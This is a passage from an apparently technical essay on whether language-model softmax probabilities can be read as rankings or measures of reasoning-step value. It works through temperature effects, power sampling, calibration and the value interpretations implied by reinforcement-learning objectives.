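| | Starts with a | Starts with b | Leader |
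|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature change | 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | b |
| Token-level, α = 2 | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.50² = 0.250 | b |
| Sequence-level, α = 2 | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | a |

Changing the sequence-level temperature keeps the order of complete sequences but can reverse the order of their first tokens, while changing the token-level temperature keeps the order of first tokens but can reverse the order of complete sequences. A researcher who says that a ranking is "robust to temperature" therefore has to specify the kind of temperature and whether the ranking is of single tokens or complete sequences.

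Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out exactly how far the two methods differ. For two possible next tokens a and b, take the odds of a against b under sequence-level temperature and divide them by the odds under token-level temperature. The result is

exp((1 − α)(H_a − H_b))

where H_a is the Rényi entropy of order α of everything that could follow a, and H_b is the same for b. In Karan and Du's example, a has one possible continuation, so H_a = 0, while b has two equally likely ones, so H_b = ln 2. With α = 2, the formula gives a factor of 2. This matches the table, where the odds of a against b are 0.160 / 0.125 = 1.28 in one case and 0.160 / 0.250 = 0.64 in the other. If the continuations of both tokens have the same Rényi entropy, the factor is 1 and the methods agree on those two tokens.

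Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper with the same main title), prove that token-level and sequence-level temperature can produce almost disjoint distributions, even for sequences of two tokens. In their construction, one first token is unlikely but has a single possible continuation, and the other is likely but has N equally likely continuations. Suppose the likely token is ten times as probable as the unlikely one, N = 10,000 and α = 2. The unlikely token starts with a probability of 0.09. Token-level temperature lowers this to 0.01, and sequence-level temperature raises it to 0.99.

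Multiplying each token-level probability by its own normalisers recovers the sequence-level order. For A, this gives 0.346 × 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.090, and for B, 0.290 × 0.52 × 0.68 = 0.102, which are the squares of 0.30 and 0.32. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use this correction to draw approximate samples from the power distribution. Their sampler extends several candidate answers at once with token-level temperature, and a candidate loses weight wherever the model's next-token distribution was spread out.

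### Does sequence-level temperature favour better reasoning?

Computing the power distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution with an unknown denominator. Their program repeatedly cuts the current text at a random position, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the relative probabilities of the two. The unknown denominator cancels in that comparison.

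On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low token-level temperature and 74.8% with power sampling at α = 4. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the same model scored 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three sampling methods scored 32.9%, 51.2% and 57.3%, and the model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning scored 53.7%.

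Most of the gain on MATH500 therefore came from lowering the ordinary temperature, and moving to whole sequences added another 5.8 points. The result suggests that, for this model and these problems, more probable solutions are more often correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that accuracy improves to the extent that a solution's log-probability and its correctness vary together under the power distribution. Such experiments provide evidence about how the model ranks complete solutions, but they don't show that it ranks individual steps by their chance of success.

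Karan and Du argue that favouring tokens with a few highly probable continuations is valuable for reasoning, because a token with many improbable continuations can trap the model in a poor line of thought. But a token can also have many continuations because the same correct argument can be phrased in many ways, and Tomihari and Sato's formula doesn't distinguish this from uncertainty about what to do. If one step can continue in ten equally likely phrasings and another in only one, the formula with α = 2 multiplies the odds against the first step by ten, compared with token-level temperature.

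### Several wordings of the same step

A model can express one reasoning step in several ways, and each wording receives only part of the step's probability. Researchers call this surface form competition. The natural remedy is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, but changing the temperature can change the ranking of these totals.

Suppose that one step has a single wording with probability 0.40 and another has two wordings with probability 0.30 each. At T = 1, the second step has the higher total, 0.60 to 0.40. Setting T = 1/3 cubes each probability before normalising, which gives 0.064 for the first step and 2 × 0.027 = 0.054 for the second. The first step now has the higher total, 0.54 to 0.46 after normalising. The order of the totals has changed, although the order of the individual wordings is the same at both temperatures. The same change could occur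 within one softmax if each wording were a single token.

If one step has a single wording with probability p, and another has n wordings with a smaller probability q each, the two totals are equal at

T = ln(p/q) / ln(n)

which is 0.415 in the example. Below that temperature the single wording leads, and above it the group does. Raising the temperature can therefore also cause a reversal. A single wording at 0.60 beats two wordings at 0.25 and 0.15 when T = 1, but loses to them by 0.47 to 0.53 when T = 2. High temperatures favour the step with more wordings, and low temperatures favour the step with the most probable wording.

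The ranking reverses only if the temperature is applied before the probabilities of the wordings are added. If they are first added at T = 1, giving totals of 0.60 and 0.40, and a temperature is then applied to those totals, the second step stays ahead at any temperature. Token-level temperature likewise kept b ahead in Karan and Du's example, because the first token's probability is already a total over all its continuations when the temperature is applied.

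The same arithmetic applies to final answers, where lowering the temperature can help. As Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out, a correct answer may be more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and seven wrong answers have 0.10 each, the model is right 30% of the time. A sequence-level temperature of 0.5 raises this to 56% without changing the order of the eight answers. On 250 MATH500 problems, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one generated answer and 79.2% with a power sampler that used 16 candidates.

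But sharpening can also make a wrong answer the most probable. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Yang, Sun and Ma, who found that power sampling can increase the total probability of correct solutions and yet make majority voting over several samples less accurate. For example, suppose that two solutions with probability 0.20 each reach the correct answer, one with probability 0.32 reaches a wrong answer, and 28 with probability 0.01 each reach different wrong answers. The correct answer leads by 0.40 to 0.32. With α = 2, its total rises to 0.43, but the main wrong answer rises to 0.55 and wins the vote.

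Reading softmax probabilities as values requires deciding what counts as one step before making any claim about rank. If "gerpus is a brimpus" and "every gerpus is a brimpus" count as one step, their combined rank can depend on the temperature T. If they count as two, each keeps its rank among single wordings under sequence-level temperature, but a step may rank low merely because its probability is split among several wordings.

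### Comparing confidence between contexts

Researchers also compare probabilities from different contexts, for example to find the puzzles on which a model is most confident or the point in a solution where its confidence becomes high. The softmax in each context has its own denominator, so changing the temperature can reverse the comparison even if the same temperature applies to every context.

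*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives an example with two contexts of three options each. The logits are −2, −3 and −3 in the first context and 0, −0.1 and −3 in the second. At T = 1, the top option has a probability of 0.576 in the first context and 0.512 in the second. At T = 3, the probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, so the model now appears more confident in the second context. The order switches at about T = 1.7.

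The reason becomes clear when the top probability is written in terms of the top option's lead over its rivals:

top probability = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j / T))

Here d_j is the top option's lead over rival j, meaning the top logit minus rival j's logit. The leads are 1 and 1 in the first context, and 0.1 and 3 in the second. At low temperatures, the nearest rival contributes almost all of the sum, so the first context ranks higher because its lead over that rival is larger (1 against 0.1). At high temperatures, every rival contributes and the ranking depends on the average lead, so the second context ranks higher (1.55 against 1).

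With only two options, the top option has a single lead, d, over its rival. Its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)), which increases with d at every temperature. If several two-option contexts share a temperature, ranking them by top probability is therefore the same as ranking them by d, and changing that temperature cannot reorder them. It can reorder them once a third option has a non-negligible probability, and language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

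Rabanser considers such swaps rare, because the two probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures and only if the logits are finely tuned. The first point is correct, but two contexts that swap at T = 1.7 stay swapped at higher temperatures, so the number of swapped pairs can grow as T moves away from 1. The example doesn't need much tuning either, since changing the second context's middle logit from −0.1 to −0.2 still gives a reversal between T = 1 and T = 3. Rabanser's experiments suggest that modest temperature changes have little effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fitting a temperature to labelled data made the probabilities more accurate but did not improve how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions.

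A larger change in temperature had a clear effect in an experiment in Cacioli's *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026). Cacioli trained a small image classifier with predictive coding, a method in which each layer of a neural network tries to predict the activity of another. Cacioli trained it ten times from different random starting points, using the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, and tested each version on 1,280 images. Cacioli measured confidence as the highest probability minus the second highest, and evaluated it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

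The classifiers' logits were about 15 times as large as those of similar networks trained with a different objective. To see how much this mattered, Cacioli divided the logits by a temperature of about 15, which left every predicted class the same. The average AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.789. A sweep over temperatures gave:

| T | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.784 |

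AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a change in AUROC proves that the order of the images changed. AUROC fell by only about 0.01 at T = 2, which fits Rabanser's view that moderate temperatures cause little reordering. Cacioli preregistered the main study but added this analysis afterwards, and the analysis covers only one small architecture and one dataset. It is good evidence that re-ranking can matter in practice, but we can infer little from it about the size of the effect for reasoning steps in a language model.

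The levelling-off at high temperatures occurs because, when T is large, the difference between the two highest probabilities is approximately the difference between their logits divided by the product of T and the number of classes. Further increases in T shrink all the differences by the same factor and no longer reorder the images. The ranking at T = 30 is therefore close to a ranking by the gap between the top two logits, which is the same at every shared temperature. In this experiment, that stable ranking was worse at separating right from wrong predictions than the ranking at T = 1, so choosing a measure because its ranking doesn't change with temperature can mean losing information about correctness.

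### When a ranking is safe

The table shows which rankings always stay the same when the temperature changes, provided one temperature applies throughout. The last two rows concern single-token steps, for which token-level and sequence-level temperature are the same.

| What the researcher ranks | Token-level temperature | Sequence-level temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens in one context | Order kept | Order can change |
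| Complete sequences from one context | Order can change | Order kept |
| Totals over several wordings | Order can change | Order can change |
| Top probabilities in different contexts with two options each | Order kept | Order kept |
| Top probabilities in different contexts with three or more options | Order can change | Order can change |

Even where the order can change, some rankings are safe. Rankings of names with several tokens are safer when the first token almost determines the rest. Suppose that two names have two tokens each and differ from the first token onwards, and that each second token has a probability of at least 0.99. At T = 0.5, the normalisers for the second tokens then lie between 0.98 and 1, so a name that leads by slightly more than 1% at T = 1 must still lead. Longer names and less predictable tokens need a larger lead.

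When steps are ranked by the total probability of their wordings, two steps can be compared by sorting each one's wordings from most to least probable and pairing them in order, with a missing wording counted as zero. If one step's wording is at least as probable in every pair, its total is at least as high at every temperature, as long as the temperature applies to complete wordings. For example, a step with wordings at 0.35 and 0.20 stays ahead of one with wordings at 0.30 and 0.15. A step with a single wording at 0.40 has no such guarantee against one with two wordings at 0.30, because the second pair is 0 against 0.30.

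A similar test for contexts with the same number of options compares the top option's leads over its rivals, sorted from smallest to largest in each context. If every lead in one context is at least as large as the corresponding lead in the other, that context's top probability is at least as high as the other's at every shared temperature. Rabanser's example fails this test because the first context's smallest lead is larger than the second's (1 against 0.1), but its largest lead is smaller (1 against 3).

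A ranking that fails these tests may still hold over the range of temperatures that people use, and anyone with the model can check by recomputing it at several temperatures. Under token-level temperature, the recomputation requires the full probability distribution at every position of every name. The normalisers can't be recovered from a published product such as 0.33 for lempus.

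## Do training objectives make these probabilities measure value?

The best argument for a cardinal reading is based on training, which normally uses a temperature of T = 1. If the training objective could be optimized only by probabilities with a known relation to the chance of success, their size would be meaningful at T = 1, regardless of how they change at other temperatures. Whether this condition holds depends on the objective.

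### Next-token prediction fixes the scale

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on written solutions both minimise cross-entropy. At each position, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Suppose three tokens follow a certain context with frequencies 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A network with logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives these probabilities at T = 1. The first row below shows its average loss on real text at three temperatures. The second shows the entropy of its probabilities, which is what the average loss would be if those probabilities were the true frequencies.

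| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on real text | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Average loss if the model's probabilities were true | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The loss on real text is lowest at T = 1 because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a lower average loss than the true frequencies. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which is the same as setting T = 0.5, would raise the loss from 0.83 to 0.99, and further training would shrink them again. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the temperature with the lowest loss on a dataset is the one at which the loss implied by the model's probabilities equals the real loss. At T = 0.5, the implied loss is 0.44 but the real loss is 0.99, so the model is overconfident.

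The statistician David Cox used this idea in 1958 to test forecasts of yes-or-no events. As Mattei and Loureiro describe it, he fitted the inverse temperature, 1/T, and tested the hypothesis that the forecasts were well calibrated, which corresponds to a value of 1. A value above 1 meant the forecasts varied too little, and a value below 1 meant they varied too much.

Cross-entropy fixes the probabilities at the training temperature, but not the logits. A developer who divided the logits by 2 throughout training would get logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the same three probabilities, so T = 1 is special only because developers train at that temperature.

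For a perfectly trained model, a probability of 0.33 means that the step comes next 33% of the time in this context in the training data. The number can't be rescaled without changing its meaning, as the claim about success probability requires, but it measures how often the step occurs, not how valuable it is. Real models only approximate this frequency, and Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning make their calibration worse.

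### A forecast of the next step is not a forecast of success

Success rates, unlike softmax probabilities, can add to more than 1, as they did for gerpus and brimpus. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines value as the probability of success, and uses the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to convert between that probability and a score z that can be any real number. The sigmoid is applied to each step separately, so a higher success rate for one step doesn't lower another's.

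The table applies separate sigmoids and a single softmax to the same scores.

| Candidates | Scores | Separate sigmoids | One softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps that nearly always succeed | 3 and 3 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| A step that rarely succeeds and one that almost never does | −2.2 and −6 | 0.10 and 0.002 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

A softmax probability compares a step only with the alternatives in the same context. Reading it as a success rate could therefore assign 98% to a step that succeeds 10% of the time, and 50% to steps that succeed 95% of the time.

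Within each row, the softmax does keep the right order, but only because these scores were success rates in another form. Next-token training gives the logits no such meaning. Suppose that the people who write the training solutions choose among steps A, B and C at a certain point, and that their choices have different success rates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the writers choose the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
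| How often they then reach the right answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model's probability after training on all solutions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model's probability after training on correct solutions only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.270 |
| Correct-only probability divided by all-solutions probability | 0.54 | 1.35 | 2.70 |

A model that fits all the solutions perfectly ranks the steps in the reverse order of their success rates, because writers choose the less successful steps more often. Removing the incorrect solutions helps, since each step's probability is then proportional to how often writers choose it multiplied by how often it succeeds. But C still ranks last, even though it never fails, because writers choose it so rarely.

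The last row divides one model's probability by the other's, which removes the effect of habit and leaves figures proportional to the success rates. Multiplying these by 0.37, the share of all solutions that are correct, gives the success rates of 0.20, 0.50 and 1.00. So two well-trained models and the overall success rate are enough to recover every step's success probability, while the probabilities from either model alone don't even rank the steps correctly.

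### Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning reveals differences

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its rule for choosing the next step is called a policy, written π(a|s) for the probability of step a in context s. Researchers often add a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average reward plus α times the entropy of the policy. (Here α is the weight of the bonus, not the exponent of the power distribution.)

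The formula for the best policy follows from the property of the softmax that Cotterell and colleagues prove, namely that it maximises the average logit plus T times the entropy. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking step a in context s. Putting Q in place of the logit and α in place of T gives

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) / α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) / α)

Now define V(s) = α ln Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) / α), so that the denominator equals exp(V(s) / α). Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

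α ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V is called the soft value of the context. When there are several steps, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward for step a plus the soft value of the context it leads to, so one can calculate every Q by working backwards from the final answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) states the relation in this notation. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the relation holds for every step, including bad ones, and that only the optimal policy and its soft values satisfy it everywhere.

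V(s) is the same for every step in a context, so it cancels when one compares two steps:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = α ln(π(a|s) / π(b|s))

If α is 0.1 and two steps have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, the first is worth 0.1 more than the second. This is a cardinal claim that depends on knowing α and on the policy being optimal.

The probabilities do not determine the absolute level of the values. With a temperature of α = 1, values of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and so do values of 11 and 10. With α = 0.1, the same probabilities could come from two excellent steps worth 1.0 and 0.9 or two bad ones worth 0.1 and 0. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) note in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that such a policy determines Q only up to an additive constant. They also note that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing α. Values of 2 and 0 with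 α = 2 give the same policy as values of 1 and 0 with α = 1, so a reader who does not know α cannot tell how large the differences between values are.

Another problem is that Q includes the entropy bonus for later steps. In Tom's puzzle, assume the reasoner is at terpus, reaching the answer earns 1, a dead end earns 0, and α = 1. Brimpus leads straight to the answer, so its Q is 1. Gerpus leads to either brimpus or lorpus, so its Q is ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. Fompus and lorpus have a Q of 0. The optimal policy gives gerpus a probability of 0.44, brimpus 0.32, and fompus and lorpus 0.12 each. After gerpus, the policy continues to brimpus only 73% of the time, so the most probable first step fails 27% of the time, while the second most probable never fails.

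Gerpus ranks first because it has two continuations, and the bonus rewards having a choice. Lowering α shrinks the problem. At α = 0.1, gerpus succeeds more than 99.99% of the time and the policy gives each step a probability of about 0.50, but gerpus is still very slightly ahead. In this puzzle, even a perfectly trained policy puts the two steps in the wrong order by chance of success at every positive α.

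### Reading any model's logits as soft values

Several researchers have argued that the relation also covers models that never went through reinforcement learning. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare ordinary language models, which normalise at each token, with energy-based models, which score each complete response and normalise once over all of them. They prove that every model of one kind matches exactly one of the other. The logit of a token equals its immediate reward plus the soft value of everything that could follow it:

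q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s followed by a)

The proof uses only the chain rule of probability, by which a token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that continue from it. In this sense, next-token prediction takes future tokens into account. The theorem holds for any logits, including those of an untrained network, so it guarantees that some reward fits the model, but that reward may be unrelated to correct answers.

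What the reward is for an ordinary language model follows from a formula in Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Reward Models*. For a complete response, it is

total reward = α ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the response with the higher probability always has the higher reward. Li and colleagues observe that responses that occur frequently in the training data receive higher rewards. A common mistake could therefore receive a higher reward than an unusual correct solution.

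The probabilities also don't determine the reward for each step. Suppose we add 5 to every logit in the context that follows step A. No probability changes, but the soft value of that context rises by 5. The implied reward for step A therefore falls by 5, and the reward for the next step rises by 5. Shifts like this can move reward freely between steps without changing the total for the response. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) describes the same structure when it writes a token's log-probability as the task reward plus value terms that cancel along a sequence.

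*From r to Q* (2024) proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the tree of possible texts, so a complete Q-function, including its level in each context, determines the reward. Probabilities leave those levels open, which is why Li and colleagues are also right that nobody can recover the true reward even with full knowledge of an expert's policy. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that a model's logits do yield a unique reward, but it gets that reward by choosing the one with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size, among those that fit the data. That choice is a convention, so the chosen reward may not be the true one.

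To connect the reward with real quality, Li and colleagues assume that the training data come from an expert who is optimal for the true reward with an entropy bonus. This is a strong assumption about human writers because it implies that two equally good solutions appear equally often, even if one is the standard textbook solution.

They then show that the error from using the model to compare two responses is at most αHε/2, where H is the length in tokens and ε is the largest difference between the log-probabilities of the expert and the model for any token in any context. This error can never exceed 1, so for a response of 500 tokens with α = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. The bound from Blondel and colleagues has a similar limitation. In practice a network only approximates the right logits, and they bound the resulting Kullback–Leibler divergence by twice the maximum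 length times the largest logit error. For 100 tokens and a logit error of 0.1, the bound is 20, which allows two very different distributions.

Blondel and colleagues tested their theory on tiny artificial language models, for which they could calculate every total exactly. The two kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, as predicted. A language model sees only the preceding text, but its logits must summarise every possible continuation. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover how hard this is to learn.

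Li and colleagues tested the reward reading on RM-Bench, which asks a model to identify the better of two responses. Reading the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave an average accuracy of 70.2%, slightly above the 70.1% of the best purpose-built reward model in their comparison. The average hides a large spread, with 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would score 50%. So the reading worked worst where answers are right or wrong, which is the case that matters for reasoning steps. (The best purpose-built model did only a little better there, at 60.6% and 54.5%.)

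They also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and its average score on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain does not show that the model's probabilities contained a separate measure of correctness. Tomihari and Sato prove that if the reward is a model's own log-probability, and a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is the starting model's power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.5, training would cube the probability of every response and renormalise, which helps only if the probable responses tend to be correct.

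*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same theory but adds a temporal-difference term to the usual next-token objective. This term ties the value of one context to the value of the next. Plain cross-entropy has no such term, so adding 5 to all the logits in one context doesn't change the loss.

### When training starts from a reference model

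Most reinforcement learning for language models penalises distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, and its solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward and Z is a constant for the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

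r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this equation. It trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without first training a separate reward model. Schulman and colleagues had derived the same relation in 2017 for reinforcement learning in general.

The implied reward depends on how much training changed a response's probability, so ranking responses by π alone can give the wrong order. Suppose training lowers the probability of response A from 0.6 in the reference model to 0.5, and raises that of response B from 0.1 to 0.3. A is still more probable, but the implied rewards are β ln(0.5 / 0.6) = −0.18β for A and β ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10β for B, plus the same constant. B's implied reward is therefore higher by 1.28β.

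For single tokens A and B, applying the same temperature T to both models changes the size of the difference between the tokens' rewards but not its sign. If T applies only to the trained model, A's reward exceeds B's when T is below about 0.29. Comparing the trained model's probabilities at T = 0.2 with a reference at T = 1 would therefore reverse the ranking.

A similar correction works for individual steps. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the optimal probability of the next token, which is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by a soft value. In this version, the soft value is the average of exp(r / β) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average simplifies to

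soft value = 1 + v × (exp(1/β) − 1)

where v is the chance that the reference model reaches the right answer from that step. The soft value rises with v, so ranking steps by π / π_ref ranks them by their chance of success. This is the strongest support for an ordinal reading that any of these objectives provides, and it names the reasoner whose success it measures, which is the reference model.

Suppose the reference model chooses steps A, B and C with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and succeeds from them 20%, 50% and 100% of the time. If exp(1/β) is 10, which makes β about 0.43, the soft values are 2.8, 5.5 and 10. After ideal training, the probabilities are 0.388, 0.381 and 0.231, so C is still the least likely step even though it always succeeds. Dividing these probabilities by the reference probabilities gives 0.65, 1.27 and 2.31, which ranks the steps correctly by success rate.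 As β approaches zero, the result approaches that of training only on correct solutions.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses a model's logits directly as Q-values, but for a modified reward, r / β + ln π_ref. The logits therefore depend on both the original reward and the reference model's probabilities, and someone who sees only the logits cannot tell which of the two made a logit high.

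The correction is exact only for an ideal policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards, read from a language model in this way, with rewards from an explicit model, which adds a small output layer to the same network. Although the two can share the same data, loss function and starting model, the implicit rewards tended to generalise worse, especially on data unlike the training data. A formula that holds for an ideal policy may therefore poorly describe what a trained network has learned.

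### Without an entropy bonus, the gap keeps growing

The simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, raises the probability of steps that earned more reward than average and lowers the probability of the others. In their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the scores inside such a softmax "action preferences" rather than "action values" because the scores do not converge to amounts of reward.

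Suppose that step A succeeds every time, step B succeeds 90% of the time, and both start with the same logit. If p is the probability of A, the average reward is 0.9 + 0.1p. An update with a learning rate of 1 raises A's logit by 0.1 × p(1 − p) and lowers B's by the same amount. The gap between them therefore grows by 0.2 × p(1 − p), which is always positive. Treating the updates as continuous gives these approximate figures:

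| Number of updates | Logit gap | Probability of A | True difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 22 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| 56 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| 313 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 2,077 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.1 |

The logit gap depends on both how much better A is and how long training has lasted. If B never succeeded, the gap would reach 1 after about two updates instead of 22. A gap of 1 could therefore indicate a large difference early in training or a small one later.

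If A and B were equally good, the average update would not change the gap between them. A preference of 0.9 to 0.1 from pretraining could then persist, and a reader might mistake it for a difference in value learned in later training.

With an entropy bonus of α = 0.1, the gap between A and B would instead settle at 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Nachum and colleagues point out that without the bonus, if there is a single best action, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 1 and every other action 0. These probabilities identify the best action, but they don't show how the other actions rank or whether the best one is good.

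### Objectives that target values directly

Some methods train a network's outputs to be values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to find paths in a graph, a task much like ProsQA. Policy gradient rewards the model at the end of a valid path. Q-learning fits the logits to the Q-function, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for moving between unlinked nodes. The same network's logits can therefore be preferences when it is trained with policy gradient and value estimates when it is trained with Q-learning.

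Schulman and colleagues show what the second kind of training adds when there is an entropy bonus. They split the soft Q-learning update into a policy gradient and a term that fits V(s) to the return the model actually receives. This term sets the level of the Q-values, so Q-values of 11 and 10 would have a different loss from Q-values of 1 and 0. But the softmax still discards the level, and a researcher who wanted it would need the logits, not just the probabilities.

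*Q-SFT* (2024) turns Q-learning into a form of supervised fine-tuning so that the probabilities themselves represent values. It describes value learning as very different from next-token prediction, and notes that the usual approach adds separate value outputs with newly initialised weights. If ordinary probabilities were already good estimates of value, neither a new objective nor new outputs would be necessary.

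### What choice frequencies can show

Long before language models, psychologists and economists faced the similar problem of inferring how much people valued each option from how often they chose it. Two results from the late 1950s give conditions under which choice frequencies reveal more than the order of people's preferences.

In a 1958 article on stochastic choice and cardinal utility, Gerard Debreu considered choices between pairs of options. His main condition is that if people choose a over b at least as often as they choose c over d, then they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. If this holds and the set of options has no gaps, which is a technical condition, one can assign each option a utility so that the more one option's utility exceeds another's, the more often people choose it over the other. These utilities form an interval scale, like Celsius temperature.

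In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), R. Duncan Luce started from a different condition, now called the choice axiom, which requires the odds of choosing a over b to stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a positive number on a ratio scale, and the chance of choosing it is its number divided by the sum for all available options.

A softmax over a fixed set of logits always satisfies Luce's axiom, with exp(z/T) as the number for each token, where z is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Discarding some tokens and renormalising therefore leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The axiom does not imply that a step with twice the probability is twice as valuable, because Luce's numbers measure a tendency to choose. Their ratios change with T, even though the axiom holds at every temperature. Since the softmax formula guarantees the axiom, satisfying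 it is no evidence about what the network has learned.

People's choices often violate the axiom when two options are nearly identical. Debreu pointed out in 1960 that adding a second recording of a symphony should mainly draw choices from the first recording, not from a different piece of music. The same problem arises with two wordings of the same reasoning step.

Economists usually derive the softmax from a model of noisy choice that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale μ, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility / μ). Utilities of 2 and 1 with μ = 1 give the same probabilities as utilities of 4 and 2 with μ = 2. No number of observed choices can distinguish the two cases, because the probabilities depend only on utility divided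 by μ.

The scale μ plays the same role as T. A standard way to sample from a softmax at temperature T is to add Gumbel noise of scale T to the model's logits and take the highest total. The sampler's T is known, but the scale of the noise in the training data is not. Suppose that people writing solutions tend to choose better steps, with some noise. Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce, at T = 1, how often they choose each step, which depends on both the step's value and the writers' carelessness. T = 1 is therefore the right temperature for predicting the writers' choices, but the unit of value remains unknown.

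Comparisons between puzzles have the same problem. If writers choose the better of two steps 88% of the time in one puzzle and 73% in another, the logit gaps are 2 and 1. The first puzzle may have a larger difference in value, or its writers may have been twice as careful. Preference data have this weakness too. As Li and colleagues explain, reward models usually assume that the chance of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Annotators who agree more often will therefore produce a larger difference in reward, even if the responses differ no more in quality.

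Economists often get around the problem by including an option's price. If travellers trade a shorter journey against a higher fare, the ratio of the time effect to the fare effect gives the value of a minute in money, and μ cancels. For reasoning steps, known success rates could serve the same purpose as prices. Suppose one candidate has a logit of 4 and succeeds 90% of the time, and another in the same context has a logit of 0 and succeeds 10% of the time. If value is linear in the logit, a third candidate with a logit of 3 should succeed 70% of the time. The first two candidates determine the line, so testing whether the relation is linear requires measuring the third candidate's success rate.

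## How is a claim about ranking tested?

Under the value reading, steps with higher probabilities are better steps. Showing that lempus has a higher probability than grimpus is not enough to establish this. To test it, a researcher picks a measure of value that does not use the model's probabilities, then ranks the candidates in each context by that measure and again by probability. The researcher scores how well the two rankings agree within each context, then averages the scores across contexts.

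### Choosing a measure of value

In a puzzle with a known graph, the simplest measure of a candidate's value is reachability, which is whether some path leads from the candidate to the right answer. A short program can check this without error. But reachability measures a candidate's value for a reasoner who never makes mistakes, and it sorts candidates only into good and bad, which leaves many tied.

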